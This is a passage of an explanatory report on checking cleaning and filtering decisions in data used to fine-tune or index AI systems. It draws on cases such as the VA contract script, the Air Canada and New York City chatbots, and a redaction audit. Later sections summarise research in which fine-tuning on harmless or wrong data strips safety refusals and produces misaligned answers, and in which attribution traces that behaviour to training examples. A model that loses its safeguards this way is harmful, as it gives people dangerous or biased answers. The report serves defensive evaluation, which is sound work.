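Lavingia told ProPublica he would never recommend following his code's output without checking it. He said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz also said staff had reviewed the whole list. In a later statement to ProPublica, he described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the specialists responsible for the contracts, and said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

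Many people at the VA said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Some employees had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. These accounts describe DOGE's work before Lavingia arrived, so they give some idea of the pressure on staff but don't show how carefully anyone checked the list from his tool.

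ProPublica confirmed that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analyzing blood samples in a research project. The VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts in all, while Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655.

If the VA had canceled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 that the script flagged. ProPublica found two dozen, which is not far above that. But the true number may be higher, because ProPublica counted only the cancellations it could identify, and lawmakers complained that the VA's own lists were incomplete. The tool may therefore have led to many cancellations or very few.

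### Why the tool matters for document preparation

Lavingia's tool was neither fine-tuned nor a RAG system. The script simply put the start of each contract into the model's input.

Companies make many of the same decisions when they prepare documents for fine-tuning or retrieval, including how much of each document to process, which version to use, where to get a figure that appears in several places, and what to do with a record that looks empty. Some already let a model judge which records to keep, as the call-transcript project did.

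Suppose a company used a similar script to decide which repair manuals belong in its search index. If one branch had scanned its manuals badly, the model would find no useful text in them and might mark them as irrelevant. That branch's customers would then get answers based on other branches' equipment. The VA's script at least produced a list of flagged contracts that an employee could object to, but a cleaning script may leave only the documents it kept, with no list of those it removed.

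### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which said the reduced rate did not apply after a trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

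In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not establish why the chatbot was wrong, and Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

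News reports sometimes state a cause that the tribunal did not establish. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy "fabricated" and cites the case as an example of AI systems making up plausible information to fill gaps in their knowledge. This may be what happened, but the date is a reason for doubt. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still chose from answers that people had written in advance.

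If Air Canada's chatbot worked that way, an employee may have written the wrong rule or failed to remove an old one. The 90-day limit and the named refund form are consistent with an outdated policy, but a language model can also invent such details. The cause matters because an outdated answer would call for better control of old text, while correcting the website's documents might do nothing to stop a model from inventing a policy.

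### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in fall 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Reporters tested it the following year and found it gave illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online.

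A missing document could explain the advice about cash, but it explains the advice about tips less well. In *Fight City Hall*, Wilkins describes how the chatbot gave some information about tips and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding documents might not have corrected that answer. Nobody has established what went wrong in either case.

After the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. When auditors asked about trash disposal for businesses, the chatbot said it had no information and that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. It also failed to give a useful answer about summer programs for a "kid 5 year old" but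 answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

The chatbot evidently had access to information about trash disposal, so a missing document can't explain its first reply, but an overly strict topic filter might. The Markup reports that after the first stories about illegal advice, the city appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer. If it did, officials may have accepted more unanswered questions to get fewer dangerous answers. That would be a value choice, and the auditors warned that people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language might be affected most. But the filter is only an inference, because a search that is too sensitive to wording could produce the same pattern.

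The auditors wrote that the inconsistent answers "may" have had another cause, the agency's repeated updates to the data behind the chatbot. An update between two questions could change an answer, but it wouldn't easily explain why capital letters made a difference. The agency attributed the inconsistency to generative AI in general.

The agency and the auditors also disagreed about how often the chatbot was wrong. The agency reported an accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 by counting all users' questions, instead of only those with a recorded response. They also noted that the agency's accuracy rate left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". In the agency's analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, 23 had received no answer.

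Estimates of user dissatisfaction differed just as much. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors' figure was 71%, the negative share of all ratings. This may be too high, because annoyed users have more reason to leave a rating. The agency preferred to divide the negative ratings by all questions, which gives around 2.25% but counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied.

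By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The notice on its page said that the test phase had ended and directed visitors to the city's website. It did not indicate whether the documents, the search or the model had been at fault.

### Why data decisions rarely become public

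ProPublica could explain the VA tool in detail because an employee or other insider gave its reporters internal material. According to GIJN, a source contacted the reporter Vernal Coleman with documents that included a memo on automating the selection of contracts. The team later received the code on a memory card, along with some of the contracts it had flagged. The reporters could therefore compare the tool's instructions with its results and with the contracts themselves. Lavingia agreed to speak on the record only after DOGE had dismissed him.

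A customer rarely has any of this. Moffatt could save a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer can't see a ticket that a filter removed two years earlier. If an assistant's data contains no complaints from one group of customers, each of its answers may still look reasonable on its own, giving those customers no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Courts don't always need to know the technical cause either. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal could decide whether the airline had been careful enough without examining the chatbot. Moffatt had no lawyer and had claimed only 880 dollars, far less than an expert investigation of the system would have cost. The best-known case about a chatbot's bad advice therefore contains almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. Elliott (2026), in *Pace the frontier?*, calls the ruling the closest thing travelers have to a rule about AI mistakes.

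Auditors can ask for more, but they depend on what the organization kept and is willing to provide. When New York's auditors recommended structured tests of the chatbot, the agency replied that it already ran them. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary was too vague for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

Sometimes the people who run a system don't know why it failed. The team at AFIR at first blamed a weak model for problems caused by a default setting, and a less persistent team might have bought a stronger model and never found the cause. A company that can correct an embarrassing answer by hand also has little reason to look for the decision that led to it, and publishing that decision could help the next customer who sues.

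Incident databases don't fill this gap when they rely on reports written by outsiders. One record of the VA case, the AI Incident Database's *DOGE's Flawed AI Tool Misinforms VA Contracts Threatening Veteran Services* (2025), reproduces a secondhand article that dates the tool's development to 2023, two years too early. The record lists the main errors that ProPublica found but leaves out most of the instructions that produced them. Counting such records can't show how often cleaning decisions cause harm unless someone first establishes what caused each failure.

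The well-documented cases also come from unusual circumstances. The VA is a public body whose contracts and spending are partly open to inspection, and the details of AFIR's faults are public because the developer wrote about them. If a private company's filter discarded every complaint from one branch, outsiders would probably not find out unless someone who had seen the complaints told them.

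## Which checks work on the data before it is used?

A company can catch some bad cleaning decisions by comparing the cleaned records with the originals before it trains a model or builds an index. Researchers have rarely measured how well these checks work. The most thorough test so far is an audit of software that removes clues to race from police reports in California.

### The race-blind charging audit

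A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make their first decision about charging someone without knowing the person's race. They read the police's written account of the incident only after staff or software have removed names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin color. Researchers at New York University and Harvard built a free tool for this called bc2, which uses a language model. Prosecutors in 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using it. In September 2026, its developers published *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, an audit of the tool.

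The evaluation of bc2 drew on 4,879 police reports from 42 states, obtained through public records requests. The main test used 1,067 reports with narratives of at least 250 words and no details already blacked out, because short or censored reports contain less to remove and would have made bc2 look better. A narrative counted as a failure if even one name or other detail that bc2 should have removed remained in it.

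Reading all the results would have taken people too long, so the researchers had GPT-5.5, a more capable model than the one in bc2, search each redacted narrative for missed details. This "critic" might miss the same details as bc2, so a person also checked a random sample of 103 reports, and the researchers used that person's labels to correct the critic's figures. The simplest form of the correction subtracts the critic's overcount in the sample from its rate for all reports. Suppose the critic finds failures in 5% of all reports. In the sample, it finds them in 6% of reports and the person finds them in 4%. The critic overstates the rate by two points, so the corrected rate is 3%.

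After redaction, 3.3% of the narratives still contained a detail that the law requires removing, compared with 98.2% before. bc2 also removes locations, hairstyles, hair color, and eye color, which the law doesn't require. When the researchers also counted locations, the share of narratives with a remaining detail was 6.7%.

The first version of bc2 failed on 30% of narratives by that broader measure. It often missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, and passages in foreign languages that hinted at someone's ethnicity. The researchers found these errors during the audit and rewrote the model's instructions, which cut the failure rate by nearly 80%. But they used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the improvement, so the real drop may be smaller.

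The general-purpose tools did far worse than bc2 on the same reports. Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of narratives and OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, while bc2 missed at least one name in 2.1%. bc2 had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on these reports, but the size of the gap is still useful to a company choosing a redaction tool.

The audit has other weaknesses besides the developers' stake in the outcome. The critic was strict and sometimes flagged a person's height or the name of a highway, details that bc2 isn't meant to remove. Only 25 of the 103 human-checked reports had at least 250 words. At a failure rate of 3.3%, about one of those 25 would fail, so the correction for long reports is rough.

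By contrast, prosecutors' offices in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed. Contra Costa County reported abandoning 678 of 17,933 race-blind reviews because race-related information had been missed, while Santa Cruz County reported abandoning 12 of 9,741 for that reason. Differences between local police reports may explain part of the gap, but the offices probably also differed in how carefully they looked. If a company relies on staff complaints to find bad redaction, its count will also depend on how carefully staff look.

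### Testing the rule as well as the software

The researchers also tested whether the law's list of details was long enough. They took 1,445 reports that stated the race of a single arrested person and had a language model score each narrative for possible clues to race, such as names, neighborhoods and clothing. A statistical model then used the scores to predict whether the person was non-White. The researchers repeated the prediction without the clues that each redaction rule would remove.

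The test measured how often the model ranked a non-White person's report above a White person's report from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Clues available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 0.821 |
| What the legally required redaction leaves | 0.702 |
| What remains without locations and the other extras | 0.627 |
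| Only basics such as the county and the alleged offense | 0.529 |

Even perfect compliance with the law would leave a score 0.173 above the basics. Removing the extra details reduces that gap to 0.098, which the researchers calculate as a 43.1% cut in the remaining racial signal. They suggest that California consider adding locations to its list.

These scores assume that the software removes everything it targets, so they measure the rules, not bc2's actual output. They also measure what a statistical model can infer, but an experienced prosecutor might do better or worse. Whether to extend the list is a value choice, because a location can help a prosecutor understand what happened, which is partly why the researchers left county names in place.

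A company could run a similar test on masked support tickets. If it masks names so that an assistant won't treat customers differently by origin, it can train a simple classifier to guess their origin from the masked text. A high score would show that masking names fails to achieve its purpose, even if the software masks every name. To run the test, the company would need to know the origin of some customers, which it might have good reasons not to collect.

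### Reading what the filter threw away

A reviewer can check redaction by reading the cleaned text to see what is still there. The records a filter keeps don't show what it removed, so someone has to read a sample of the discarded records to catch rules that remove useful ones.

Lawyers already do this with company records. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it often finds with keyword searches. The documents a search leaves behind are called the "null set". In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over a drug's price, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required a random sample of the null set. The judge reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents and that a sample can show how many. The drug company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it.

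The sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400, however many millions of documents the null set contains.

Such a sample can miss relevant documents, as a later case shows. Favro's 2023 order in a patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, describes a null set of 590,706 documents. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of them at random and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed a search that combined two people's names with words for the product. The search found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

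Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, thought this cast doubt on the sampling. But the sample covered only one document in 246, so it had about an 11% chance of including any of the 28. A random sample can estimate how much is missing overall, but it will usually miss a small cluster. A company should therefore also search its discards for subjects it especially wants to keep, such as battery fires or wrongly refused refunds.

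A small error rate among the discards can also hide a large loss. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 useful tickets and discards 50,000 others, then reads 2,400 of the discards and finds that 1% were useful. That suggests it lost about 500 useful tickets, so the filter kept only about two thirds of the useful ones. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be from 57% to 75%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for exaggerating how precisely such samples measure the share of relevant documents found. It also objects to checking only sophisticated software while exempting keyword rules and human reviewers. At AFIR, this would mean checking the simple rule that dropped password resets as well as any model that grades tickets.

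Another mistake is to keep drawing samples until one looks clean. If 1% of discards are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If a team keeps adjusting its filter without improving it, and tests up to five such samples, it has a 90% chance of seeing a clean one. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns of this bias in legal searches. The team can avoid it by fixing the number of tests in advance and saving a final sample for the finished filter.

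Reading flagged records can also show that a rule removes far too much. *SHELF* (2026) describes a collection of artificial documents for testing library cataloging. One check was meant to remove documents that stated their own catalog labels, but it flagged 15% to 20% of documents, mostly wrongly, because it matched the same words in ordinary sentences. After the developers limited the check to places such as headings, it flagged 2.48% of the collection.

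### How many records to read

If 1% of the records a filter discarded should have been kept, a random sample of 300 discards has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them. For other error rates, the sample size that gives the same chance is roughly three divided by the rate, or about 60 records for a 5% error rate and 3,000 for a 0.1% rate.

Checking 300 records at a minute each takes five hours. AFIR discarded 6,273 tickets. A 1% error rate would mean that about 63 of them were discarded by mistake, and one person could have tested for that in a day.

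One mistake in a sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, which could be anywhere from almost zero to just under 2%. If the sample contains no mistakes, the team can be fairly confident the rate is below 1%, provided the reader didn't miss any useful records.

This confidence applies only to the discards as a whole. If a group of customers accounts for 2% of the discards, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of that group's records. If 10% of the group's discards were mistakes, those six records would have only a 47% chance of including one. Finding 300 of the group's records by random sampling would require reading about 15,000 discards.

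Sampling each group separately takes much less work. If 10% of the discards from the small group were errors, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. A team with ten groups could read 30 discards from each in the same five hours, though it would then notice only fairly large problems in each group.

When the team combines the results, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the discards. If 10% of the small group's discards were mistakes and 1% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. A simple average of the two rates would give 5.5%. In bc2, the person checked a larger share of the short reports than of the long ones, so each checked short report counted as about 26 reports and each checked long one as about 140.

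The choice of groups is a value choice, as it was in the image deduplication experiment. A team can also sample by the filter's confidence. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a scientific review, used a language model to decide which studies to include. The review team read a larger share of the model's medium-confidence rejections than of its high-confidence ones. Of 60 medium-confidence rejections, nine deserved another look, and further screening added 12 studies to the review.

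### Using a model to look for problems

The climate researchers also reran the same model with the same rules on 2,497 rejected studies. The second run picked out 154 for closer examination, and 25 of them ended up in the review. Rerunning a model is therefore an easy way to find unstable decisions, but it can't find mistakes that the model makes every time.

An AI agent can also look for patterns that nobody has thought of. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an agent access to the Slovak part of FineWeb2, 26.5 million web documents collected for pretraining. The agent could count and search documents and read up to 300 of them. Its instructions didn't name any expected problem. For each problem it found, it wrote a rule that selects the affected documents.

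Three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, produced seven such rules. The largest problem was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the documents and had passed all of FineWeb2's filters. Other rules found spam, and Czech text that the language filter had labeled as Slovak.

A native speaker then labeled samples of the selected documents without knowing which rule had selected them. For six of the rules, 53% to 100% of the labeled documents were defective, compared with 8% in a random sample. The seventh rule was meant to find machine-translated pages, but only 7% of its labeled documents were defective. Without the human labels, that rule could have removed thousands of decent documents.

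When Šuppa and colleagues simply showed the same model 300 documents that the language filter had been unsure about, it found more confirmed problems than the agent had, at less than half the cost. Unlike this simpler method, the agent measured how common each problem was and explained why the filters had missed it. Both methods looked only at documents that the filters had kept. A company could search its discarded documents in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

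### Comparing retention rates by group

The team can find mistaken removals by reading discarded records, and comparing retention rates between groups shows where to look. The team marks each record's group before the first filter runs and calculates each group's retention rate after every step. Once the groups are known, this takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time.

Suppose one branch supplies 200 tickets and the others 1,800, and the filters keep 60% of the branch's tickets and 75% of the rest. That 15-point gap is about four times what chance would typically produce with this many tickets, so something about the branch's tickets must explain it. With only 20 tickets from the branch, the same gap could easily be chance.

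The explanation may be harmless. The branch might have an automatic system that files every ticket twice, or its staff might write short notes that fail a length rule. The rates can't distinguish between these cases, so someone still has to read the branch's discarded records.

Equal retention rates don't prove that a filter treats groups equally. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model trained by Swiss public institutions. For each of nine languages, its developers removed the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores, so the retention rate at that step was the same for all nine. But if 1% of the documents in one language are toxic and 10% in another, the filter must remove many harmless documents in the first and leave at least half of the toxic ones in the second.

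The hardest part is often finding out which group a record belongs to. A company usually knows the branch, the product and the customer's chosen language, but rarely the customer's dialect or disability. Software that infers these from the text can mislead. The dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues used was usually wrong even on the texts it scored as most likely to be in African American Language. Speakers of the dialect recognized it more often, in 44.7% of cases, in texts scored as only 50% to 60% likely, so a stricter cutoff would have made the group labels worse.

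Retention rates are harder to measure for rare groups. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) estimates that African American English appears in about 0.12% of the requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, or 120 in every 100,000. If a detector found all 120 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about nine in ten flagged requests would be false alarms. A retention rate based on the flagged requests would mostly describe requests not written in African American English. The researchers decided not to use the requests their detector had selected.

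Researchers have tested the comparison on web text, where it showed the gaps described earlier between men and women and between dialects. Published results from company archives are hard to find.

### Having experts review the definitions

Some cleaning mistakes come from the definition that a filter or labeling model applies. Counting and sampling won't reveal them if the person reading the sample uses the same definition. The script used to judge contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't define "core medical/benefits". A nurse shown a draft list of what counted as patient care might have asked about ceiling lifts.

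The team should give the expert real records along with the definition to get useful comments. The expert labels perhaps 30, including some that seem borderline, and explains each disagreement with the existing labels. The team then rewrites the definition and tries it on new records. Each round takes a few hours of the expert's time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) studies a way to reduce that time, again by sending people the records on which several models disagree.

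Revising a definition doesn't always improve it. The same paper cites an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote their instructions to a labeling model without correct answers to check the results against. Only nine had improved the model's accuracy after four or more rounds. Clearer definitions did help labelers agree in the political science study by Nakamura and colleagues. Neither experiment trained an assistant on the labels, so the benefit to the finished system remains a reasonable guess.

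When a definition concerns values, the people it affects have relevant expertise too. The Apertus developers wrote a charter of 11 principles for their model and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed. But few people would reject principles with names like "Preventing Harm" and "Respectful Communication", so the survey couldn't show how residents would want the model to handle a hard case. A company would probably learn more by showing customers two real replies and asking which one its assistant should imitate.

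### Calibrating a classifier on human labels

Before a model labels or filters a whole archive, people should label a sample to see how often the model is right. The Apertus developers did this for the prompts in one of the last stages of training. They wanted to separate ideologically controversial prompts from ordinary ones because a standard reward model would score answers to the ordinary prompts, while another model would score answers to the controversial ones against the charter. Answers to a mislabeled prompt would be scored by the wrong standard.

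In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe how developers used 800 labels from volunteers to choose and calibrate a classifier, which then labeled the complete dataset. The developers compared several models and instructions, and the best combination agreed with the volunteers 73% of the time. The volunteers worked in a web application connected to the stored data, so labeling and training could go on at the same time.

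The classifier's accuracy was 73% partly because the volunteers disagreed about what is controversial. They were unanimous on only 52% of the items, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time. All the volunteers came from two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and a more varied group might have labeled the items differently. The accuracy figure measures how well the classifier reproduces these volunteers' judgment, so it is useful only if the developers want that judgment.

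Checking a model's labels against a person's can prevent a much worse choice of model. In *CompOrca* (2026), researchers looked for refusals and similar non-answers in a public collection of fine-tuning examples. On 450 examples that a person had labeled, one model agreed with the person 83.3% of the time and another only 50.7%. The second model's output alone might not have revealed how often it disagreed.

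The CompOrca researchers also ran the better model five times on each example. When all five runs labeled an example a non-answer, a human agreed in 130 of 150 cases (87%), so a model can be consistent and still wrong. The human labels are also limited, because the same person wrote the definition, the model's instructions and most of the labels. A second person independently applied the definition to 150 examples, but this could only test whether the definition was clear.

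A company can run this check with a few hundred labels. It should draw the records at random before any filter runs, and the people labeling them shouldn't see the model's answers. If three people each label 800 records at half a minute per record, the work takes 20 hours in total.

The company should set some of the labels aside until it has chosen a model. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the instructions on 100 records, and each version has a true accuracy of 73%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will probably score about 81% by luck. The labels set aside would show that it is no better than the others.

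The company also needs to break down the overall accuracy by group and by type of mistake. Of 800 randomly chosen records, only about 16 will come from a group that makes up 2% of the archive, so the company has to label extra records from that group. A filter that lets through ten useless tickets does less harm than one that discards ten reports of a dangerous fault.

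## Which problems appear only when the finished model is tested?

A dataset can pass every check on its contents and still produce a model that behaves badly. Nobody can see a record's effect just by reading it, because the effect depends on the model and on the other records. A company therefore also has to test the finished system, and can sometimes trace bad answers back to the examples that caused them.

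### The same records, different results

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same harmless programming examples. Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate for harmful requests across seven safety tests fell from 78.1% to 13.6%, while Qwen3-4B's fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between the two models' drops is far larger than 26 points, the most that Cao and colleagues saw from chance alone.

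A record's effect also depends on the other records used with it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong advice about careers, cars and education. Training on a selected 5% of the bad advice could produce more misaligned answers than training on all of it, although the other 95% was also wrong. In a RAG system, a wrong document often does little harm if the search also returns a correct one, as the experiment with damaged exam articles showed.

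### Training with and without one cleaning step

The most direct way to test a cleaning step is to leave it out. The team prepares two datasets that differ only in that step, trains the same starting model on each with the same settings, and asks both finished models the same questions. If the step removes 20% of the records, the team should also train a model on data with a random 20% removed. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference between the models came from which records were removed or from how many.

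One run of each version isn't enough to compare them, because scores vary by chance from run to run. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of *s* points and the team trains *n* models per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). If *s* is 8 and the team trains three models per version, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. With 12 models per version, that threshold falls to about 6.5 points.

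The number of models to train rises with the number of cleaning steps. A team with ten steps and three runs per version would have to train 33 models, three with every step and three for each version that leaves one step out. These tests could still miss the effect of steps that overlap. If a length filter and a quality filter both remove short complaints, switching off either one changes almost nothing, because the other still removes them. Testing every combination of ten steps would take 1,024 versions. To train fewer models, the team could start by switching off all the filters at once and investigate further only if the behavior changes.

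The same test takes much less compute for a RAG system because the team can build two indexes, one with the cleaning step and one without, without changing the model. It should compare the answers question by question, since the average stays the same if the step corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Here too, a difference based on few answers may be due to chance. If ten answers change, eight for the worse and two for the better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

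A RAG system also lets the team see which passages the model received. After a bad answer, they can remove one passage at a time and repeat the question until the answer changes. This identifies the responsible document without access to the model's weights, but it fails if two passages contain the same mistake.

### Asking the same questions before and after

In a before-and-after test, the team writes a fixed list of questions before training, asks the original model each question several times, and saves the answers. After training, the team repeats the questions on the trained model with the same settings and reads the answers that changed. The table gives invented examples for a support assistant.

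| What the question tests | Example | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | One billing complaint, written in standard English, in dialect and by a second-language speaker | Worse advice for one of the writers |
| Superseded policies | "I bought this in May. Can I still return it?" | The return period for later purchases |
| Requests to refuse | "My ex has an account with you. What's the address?" | The address |
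| Harmless requests that sound harmful | "How do I kill a frozen payment?" | A refusal |
| The training subject | "Can I leave it on overnight?", asked about a heater in the tickets and about a lamp | Dangerous advice about the heater only |

General safety tests can miss the changes that matter most to a company. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that pushed it to violate fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that justified a decision by a characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

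Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If so, the model lost two refusals and gave seven more biased justifications, and the second change is harder to dismiss. The original model had also done badly on these prompts, so a team that looked only at the change would have missed most of the problem. After Seth and colleagues repaired the model, its general refusals rose to 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, but its fair-lending refusals only returned to 8.3%.

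Medical models also need to be tested with questions about particular groups. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups. The list should also include follow-up questions, because some faults appear only after a few messages. On the *JMedEthicBench* test, the two medical models built from Qwen3 had scores that dropped below 4 by the third turn of a conversation.

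Dubiński and colleagues, who ran the poisonous-recipe experiment, wrote their questions in pairs, one general and one related to the training subject, and asked each question 100 times. Repetition matters because misbehavior can be rare. If a model misbehaves 4.3% of the time, as one did on a sea-related question, asking ten times has only a 36% chance of revealing it.

Test questions that resemble the training data can reveal problems that did not appear in earlier tests. In the original tests, models trained on insecure code seemed safe when the users in the training examples wanted the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

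### When the test itself is wrong

Researchers usually have another model judge the answers, and this can go wrong after fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The model then often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, partly because the model had stopped writing sentences.

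A company that trains a model to sort tickets into categories could have this problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether answers are coherent, and suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the model's task. For a ticket sorter, that could mean checking where it sends a threat or a report of a fire.

The choice of test questions can reverse the conclusion. After the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one public set of harmful requests and more on another. Results also depended on whether the judge looked for refusals or for harmful content, because a model can respond safely to a dangerous request without refusing it. A team has to decide whether it wants refusals or safe answers, since a refusal could be the worse response to a customer asking about an overdose.

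### Tracing bad answers to training examples

Data attribution starts from the finished model's behavior and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Each example moves the model's weights in some direction during training. To trace a bad answer, data attribution compares that direction with the one that would make the answer more likely. If the two are similar, the example probably made the bad answer more likely.

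Suppose a model has only two weights, and the direction for a bad answer is (2, 2). A training example that pushes the weights by (3, 1) gets a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. An example that pushes them by (1, −3) gets 1 × 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so it makes the bad answer less likely. The fuller version of the score is *b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*, where *g* is the example's push, *b* is the direction for the bad behavior, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

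Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 of OpenAI's examples of wrong career advice. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, and another model scored the answers for alignment. They calculated the direction for misalignment from both good and bad answers, with opposite signs so that the score wouldn't just pick up features common to all advice. Then they removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each.

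| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Hardly changed |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | Hardly changed |
| The 20% that attribution rated most influential | About 40% |
| The 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |
| The 20% that attribution rated least influential | Almost 55% |

The classifier, WildGuard, had correctly labeled all the examples unsafe, and the researchers ranked them by its confidence. That ranking was a poor guide to which ones did the most damage. But after the researchers used attribution to remove the most influential fifth, the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, because the remaining advice was also wrong.

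Company data would normally also contain good advice, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the test with a mixture that was half good and half bad. They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one. The classifier scored 0.9998 and attribution 0.9171. Even so, removing the top 20% of examples by attribution left the model slightly less misaligned.

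This happens because a filter that removes 20% of this mixture can't remove all the bad advice. If everything the classifier removes is bad, the share of bad advice in the remaining data falls from 50% to 37.5%. About 96% of what attribution removed was bad, which leaves a share of 38.5%. Attribution left slightly more bad advice in the data, but the advice it removed was more harmful. A team that can identify bad advice almost perfectly should remove all of it, and attribution would then add little.

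It isn't obvious from reading the most influential examples why they matter. One told a paralegal who wanted to work in software to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the relationship was moderate, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation. OpenAI's earlier comparison of subtle and absurd errors had found a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

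The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from Qwen and Llama models were useful for filtering OLMo's training data, but less useful than OLMo's own scores. For career and educational advice, the rankings from some pairs of models had little or even negative correlation.

### Screening ordinary examples

The ordinary examples that weaken refusals are harder to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a toxicity filter can miss them entirely. Several recent tools instead score how an example would change the model.

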